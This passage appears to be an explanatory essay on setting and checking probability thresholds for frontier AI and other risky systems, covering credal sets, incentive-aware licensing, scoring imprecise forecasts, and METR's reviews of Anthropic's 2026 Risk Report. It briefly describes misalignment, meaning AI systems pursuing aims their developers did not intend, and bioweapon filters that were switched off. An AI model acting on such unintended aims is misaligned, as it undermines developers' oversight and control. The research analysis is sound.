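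For frontier AI, 16 companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them define those thresholds by capability instead of probability. In 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that most criteria were still defined by capability. A capability threshold might require extra safeguards once a model can give useful help with a biological weapon, but it doesn't account for how many people would try to build one or how well others could stop them. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations is even less direct, since it only identifies models that need closer scrutiny.

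ARIA's proposed test for deploying an AI system is the threshold rule, except that the agency does not specify the limit.

### For and against one fixed limit

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) give several arguments for setting limits on the probability and severity of harm. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot respond to an unwelcome estimate by deciding that the risk is acceptable. Measuring the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units helps the company spend its safety budget where it does the most good. A limit on harm also leaves engineers free to find better safeguards, whereas a list of required safeguards may soon be out of date.

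A main objection to permission thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. Using the upper probability partly answers this, because a poorly understood risk gets a wide range of probabilities and therefore a high upper probability. But many systems may then be refused permission because there is too little evidence about their risks.

A strict limit also gives assessors an incentive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result. This also works with upper probabilities. If each assessor bounds the probability that one stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did, the product of the bounds is an upper bound on the probability that the whole attack succeeds. For example, five stages bounded at 0.2 each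 give an overall bound of 0.00032.

A single limit also applies regardless of how cheaply a risk could be reduced. British regulators and many others therefore use two limits. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Under this test, the plant could not justify a nearly worthless run at an upper probability of 0.0009 merely by pointing out that the limit is 0.001. Critics object that the test is vague and can discourage useful innovation.

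US nuclear regulation is also becoming more flexible. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53, an optional new route to a licence that is less prescriptive than the existing ones. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*. Some commenters had found the drafts too rigid, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the final text includes more on alternative approaches to risk. This flexibility suits reactors unlike any now in service, but it gives applicants more room to choose a measure that makes their design look good.

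Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until risk estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions about frontier AI but not determine them. A company that exceeds a limit might, for example, have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is sensible where people make the final decision, but no person weighs the estimates when an automated verifier approves thousands of actions an hour.

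The NRC applies its risk guidelines more strictly when operators approve their own changes than when its staff review them. Staff treat the boundaries as "intentionally blurry" and examine a change more closely the nearer it comes to one. Operators may not count a guideline as met if the calculated risk exceeds it, and must send the case to the agency if they still want to go ahead. An AI verifier could work the same way, applying the threshold τ strictly to whatever it approves alone and referring the rest to people who can weigh the benefits of acting and the danger of doing nothing.

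## Who sets the width of the set, and how the choice can be checked

A strict threshold achieves little if the operator can choose the set to which it applies. With the plant's limit of 0.001 and the same evidence across each row, one setting can decide whether the controller runs:

| Choice | Passes with | Upper probability | Fails with | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share ε left open around an estimate of 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
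| Walley's s, after 1,500 clean runs | 1 | 0.0007 | 2 | 0.0013 |
| Radius of a Wasserstein ball, every sample at distance 2 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| α, for the four theories about the sensor | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.3 | 0.0035 |
| Engineers in the convex hull | 1 to 4 | 0.001 | 1 to 5 | 0.004 |

Some of these settings are easy to criticize. For instance, the theorem of Bengio and colleagues gives no guarantee when α is 0.3 or 0.4. But Walley advised a value of s between 1 and 2, and the controller passes with s = 1 and fails with s = 2. An operator could therefore get a pass by choosing s = 1 without doing anything improper.

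The operator also has a motive to choose a small ε. Suppose a run without harm gains 1 and harm costs 999, but the operator pays only 99 of that and the town pays the rest. The operator then breaks even at a harm probability of 0.01, ten times the plant's limit. Choosing a smaller ε also saves the operator the cost of better sensors.

### What each possible chooser knows and wants

The developer of a system usually knows most about how it can fail, and gains most from a narrow set. A regulator doesn't share in the profits, but people may blame it more for an accident it allowed than for a safe system it kept out, so it has reason to prefer a wide set. It also knows less about the system than the developer does. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that companies can keep their data, training methods and model weights private, so a regulator may see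 only how a system behaves on a finite number of tests.

Independent reviewers can have the necessary skill and no stake in a launch, but they depend on the developer for access. The public bears the harm and shares in the benefits. ARIA wants research on how diverse groups can deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications, and on formulas for combining their preferences when those preferences are only partly known. Such groups could reasonably choose between 95 and 99.9 per cent confidence that a set contains the true model, but few of their members could say whether the parameter s should be 1 or 2.

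Once the public has chosen a confidence level, specialists can use it to calculate the radius of a Wasserstein ball. No confidence level determines ε or s, so someone must choose them by judgment. The regulator is the best candidate, if it starts with a wide set and lets the developer narrow it by supplying evidence.

### Licences that only compliant companies want

Singh and colleagues study how a regulator can make companies act on what they know without having to reveal it. The regulator's credal set 𝒫₀ is not a set of harm models here. It contains every distribution of test results that breaks the rule. A company pays a fee C to enter the market and picks a licence π, which limits what it can earn to π(z) if the tests produce the evidence z. No licence is worth more than R. The regulator offers a licence only if

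$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}_0}E_P[\pi(Z)]\le C.$$

The fee is again a selling price, because the upper expectation of the licence over all rule-breaking systems is at most the fee. A company that knows its system breaks the rule can't expect to get back more than the fee, so it stays out. A company with a compliant system enters if some licence on offer has an expected value above C.

Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme can sort companies perfectly in this way exactly when 𝒫₀ is closed and convex. To see why convexity matters, suppose two systems break the rule but a company that tosses a coin between them complies. Any licence's expected value to this company is the average of its expected values to the two systems, so if the average exceeds C, at least one of those two values does too. The regulator must therefore either admit a rule-breaker or keep out a company that complies.

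A limit on a single probability of harm meets the condition if a system exactly at the limit counts as breaking it. A limit that must hold in each of several test conditions generally does not. Suppose one controller causes harm with probability 0.0016 when the sensor reads low and never when it reads high, and another does the reverse. Each breaks a limit of 0.001 in one of the two conditions. A system that chooses between them by a fair coin toss causes harm with probability 0.0008 in both conditions, so it complies. Singh and colleagues give accuracy in the worst group as an example of such a rule, and a limit on an upper probability over several test conditions has the same form.

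They suggest that the regulator could forbid the whole convex hull of 𝒫₀. If the tests cover both conditions equally, the two probabilities of harm must then add up to less than 0.001. This rule excludes the coin toss, but it also excludes a controller that gives 0.0006 in each condition without any randomising. It is also unclear whether the coin toss is a trick, since it does halve the highest probability of harm.

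An ordinary approval test can attract bad systems even if it seldom makes mistakes. If it wrongly approves 5 per cent of rule-breaking systems, and approval is worth more than 20 times the fee, companies gain on average by submitting systems they know to be bad. To remove this incentive, the rate of wrong approvals has to be at most C/R, where C is the fee and R is the value of approval.

When evidence arrives over time, the company can bet on its own system. In a version for the plant, the licence's value starts at the fee, C. Each clean run multiplies the value by 1 + 0.001λ and each harmful run by 1 − 0.999λ, where the company chooses the stake λ between 0 and 1. Whatever the stake, the expected multiplier is 1 at a harm rate of exactly 0.001 and never above 1 at higher rates. With λ = 1, the value reaches 20 times the fee after about 3,000 clean runs, but a single harmful run would divide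 it by a thousand. A company whose true rate is 0.0002 does best in the long run with a stake of about 0.8, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. At that stake, it typically needs about 6,300 runs to reach 20 times the fee.

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments:

- They forbade three distributions over three outcomes, each slightly uneven, and let a company mix them into an even one. A regulator that tested against the three separately granted a licence. One that tested against their convex hull did not.
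- They trained two networks to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background usually gives the answer away. The fee was 15 and the cap 250. The network trained to do well on every combination of bird and background reached the cap. The ordinary network never recovered its fee.
- They required the rates at which a system gives a favourable prediction to two groups to differ by less than 0.6. Their betting score overstates the difference, so companies with a gap of 0.5, who comply, might stay out. Companies took part at 0.45.

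These are simulations of companies that maximise expected profit and know how their own systems will perform. In the bird experiment, the regulator built its forbidden set from a network trained the same way as the rule-breaker's, so it already knew which shortcut to look for. Singh and colleagues warn that a badly chosen 𝒫₀ could lend "false legitimacy to weak compliance standards". Somebody still has to choose the set, and here a *wider* set is stricter.

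### The largest error that still passes

The developer can avoid choosing ε by reporting the largest value at which the action still passes. With a central estimate p₀(H) of 0.0002 and a limit τ of 0.001, that is

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{\tau-p_0(H)}{1-p_0(H)}=\frac{0.0008}{0.9998}\approx 0.0008.$$

The controller passes if the chance that the engineers' model is wrong is at most about 1 in 1,250, and readers can judge whether they trust the model that much. A better central estimate would hardly help, because ε* can never exceed τ. The same idea works for other settings, such as s. After 10,000 clean runs, the controller passes for any s up to 10, well above Walley's range, but after 1,500 runs it passes only for s up to 1.5.

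The developer still chooses the *kind* of error. A density ratio class, which only reweights outcomes, lets the odds of harm rise about fivefold before the controller fails. "Safe even if we are wrong by a factor of five" sounds far more reassuring than "safe unless there is more than a 1 in 1,250 chance that our model is wrong", although both describe the same estimate and limit. The developer may also claim that the probability of harm is at most 0.01 even if the model is wrong. That claim alone raises ε* a hundredfold, to 0.0008/0.0098, or about 0.08. A report of ε* should therefore state what the open share may contain.

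### Fixing the width before the results

Engineers can claim 95 per cent confidence for a set only if they decide how to build it before they see the data. Suppose they can defend twenty methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of producing a set that misses the true model. If the misses were independent, at least one of the twenty sets would miss it 64 per cent of the time. An operator who computes all twenty and publishes the narrowest cannot claim 95 per cent confidence for that set.

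The remedy is to register the method, the list of experts and the settings with someone outside the company before testing begins. If the engineers later learn something they had not foreseen, for example that a sensor can stop working, they should be free to widen the set at once, but they should narrow it only under the registered method or with new data.

Revisions between reports need similar care. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes. An update may well be an improvement, but to show that it didn't produce the verdict, a company can apply both the old and new thresholds to the same evidence.

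### Testing the method on common events

Registration can't show that the registered set is wide enough. To test that, the engineers can use the same method to bound the probability of something that happens often. Suppose the method gives an abnormal chlorine reading an upper probability of 0.05 per day, whatever happened on earlier days. In 1,000 days there should be at most about 50 such readings. Eighty would be more than four standard deviations above 50, which is strong evidence that the set is too narrow.

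A range from 0 to 1 would pass this test every time, so we would like a score that also rewards precision. Such scores exist for single probabilities. The Brier score, for example, gives a forecaster a penalty of (q − x)², where q is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who believes the probability is p can minimize their expected penalty only by reporting q = p. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*.

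Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this result to argue that one cannot both judge beliefs by their accuracy and represent them by sets of probabilities.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* proves that a proper score for imprecise forecasts must ignore what people report. A score is proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every distribution the forecaster considers possible. Suppose Ann believes that the probability of harm is exactly 0.0002, and Bob believes only that it lies between 0 and 1. If the probability is 0.0002, Ann's report must do at least as well as Bob's, or she would have a reason to copy him. Bob's range includes 0.0002, so his report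 must also do at least as well as hers, and the two tie. In the same way, Bob's range ties with every other exact forecast when that forecast's probability is the true one. This can happen only if the score ignores what people report.

There are ways around the theorem, though each has a drawback. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* proposes paying forecasters a share of what the decision-maker gains by acting on the forecast. The decision-maker averages the extreme distributions in the reported set, using weights drawn at random after the report. Because any weights might be drawn, every extreme distribution can affect the payment, and reporting the set honestly is strictly best, provided that each possible distribution has its own best action. But to keep a developer honest, its share would have to outweigh its profit from getting permission.

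Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, ask which single forecasts a person with a set of probabilities would find acceptable under an ordinary proper score. This depends on the person's decision rule. Under E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts make up the whole set, and under maximality they make up its closed convex hull. Γ-maximin gives one number, which for the Brier score is the member of the range closest to 1/2. For a range from 0.0002 to 0.004, that number is 0.004, which is the upper probability the verifier wants.

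They also describe a bookmaker who must quote prices to someone who already knows whether the event will happen. The bookmaker's only safe quotes are to buy at 0 and sell at 1. A reviewer who had to bet against a well-informed developer would also have reason to report the vacuous range, from 0 to 1.

### Calibration as fair insurance

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, do not require the scoring rule to be strict. In their set-up, the data come from several sources, such as different US states. An agent uses the forecast to choose an action by Γ-maximin, and the forecast is scored by the resulting loss. Under the worst source, the true set of distributions never scores worse than a rival forecast, though a single distribution may tie with it for a particular kind of loss.

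Their other test treats the forecaster as an insurer, who charges the agent the upper expected loss and pays for whatever loss occurs. A forecast passes if the insurer doesn't lose money on average under any source:

$$\sup_{P}\,E_P[\text{loss}-\text{premium}]\le 0.$$

A set that contains the true set always passes the test. A set strictly narrower than the true set fails for at least one kind of loss but may pass for others. Engineers who test their set only on abnormal readings could therefore miss that it is too narrow for another kind of loss.

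A good score doesn't guarantee a pass either, since Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the best-scoring forecast can set its premium too low. They tested several methods of predicting who has a job on census data from the 50 states. Reporting the whole set, with one model per state, almost never understated the loss, while methods that gave single probabilities sometimes understated it badly. But the set could lead to worse decisions. When overlooking a person's job counted as a loss of 0.7 and wrongly predicting one counted as a loss of 0.3, the loss in the worst state was about a fifth higher with the set than with the best single forecast. A verifier that mainly wants to avoid understating harm should accept that extra loss.

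### Reviews of real risk reports

No risk report by an AI developer from 2025 or 2026, and no outside review of one, seems to give a range for the probability of harm and say who set it. Anthropic's August 2026 report states its headline claims in words. It describes expected harm from known misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) as "low", and unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive as "very unlikely". Four claims support the second of these, each worded no more strongly than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into the stronger claim is reasonable if they don't share a weakness.

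Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the independent evaluator METR, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied on Anthropic's report alone. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions.

METR had extensive non-public data for another part of the Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July "were low", but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The agreement is hard to interpret because one party might use "low" to mean a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.0001.

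Individuals do give numbers, such as the estimate reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, but that estimate is a personal opinion, not a range the company uses to make decisions.

Reviewers also need to check whether the safeguards that a model assumes are in place. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that it had downgraded its own verdict from February. A credal set containing only models in which the filters always run would have left out what was happening. ARIA expects such checks to matter more as AI systems produce more of the proofs, because errors will then be most likely in the specifications and assumptions. It also wants regulators to have good reason to believe that a proof they receive is about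 the system they are reviewing.

### Harms that nobody has seen

None of these checks tests a bound on a harm that has never happened. Suppose one team puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at no more than 10⁻⁴ and another at no more than 10⁻⁶. Under either bound, a century without a catastrophe has a probability of at least 0.99. If the two figures were scored as forecasts, their Brier scores would be 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹² for each year without a catastrophe, a difference too small to influence anyone. In a year with a catastrophe, both scores would be almost exactly 1.

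Licences have the same limit. At the rate of the plant's bets, it would take about three billion clean runs to reach 20 times the fee and so show that a harm has a probability below 10⁻⁹ per run. Finding the largest ε that passes requires no data, but readers learn from it only how much they must trust the model.

A good record of bounding common events is evidence for the bound on a rare harm if the events and the harm have the same causes. Accurate bounds on abnormal chlorine readings support the bound on overdoses to the extent that the readings and the overdoses come from the same pumps and sensors. They are not evidence about overdoses caused by an intruder who takes over the controller.
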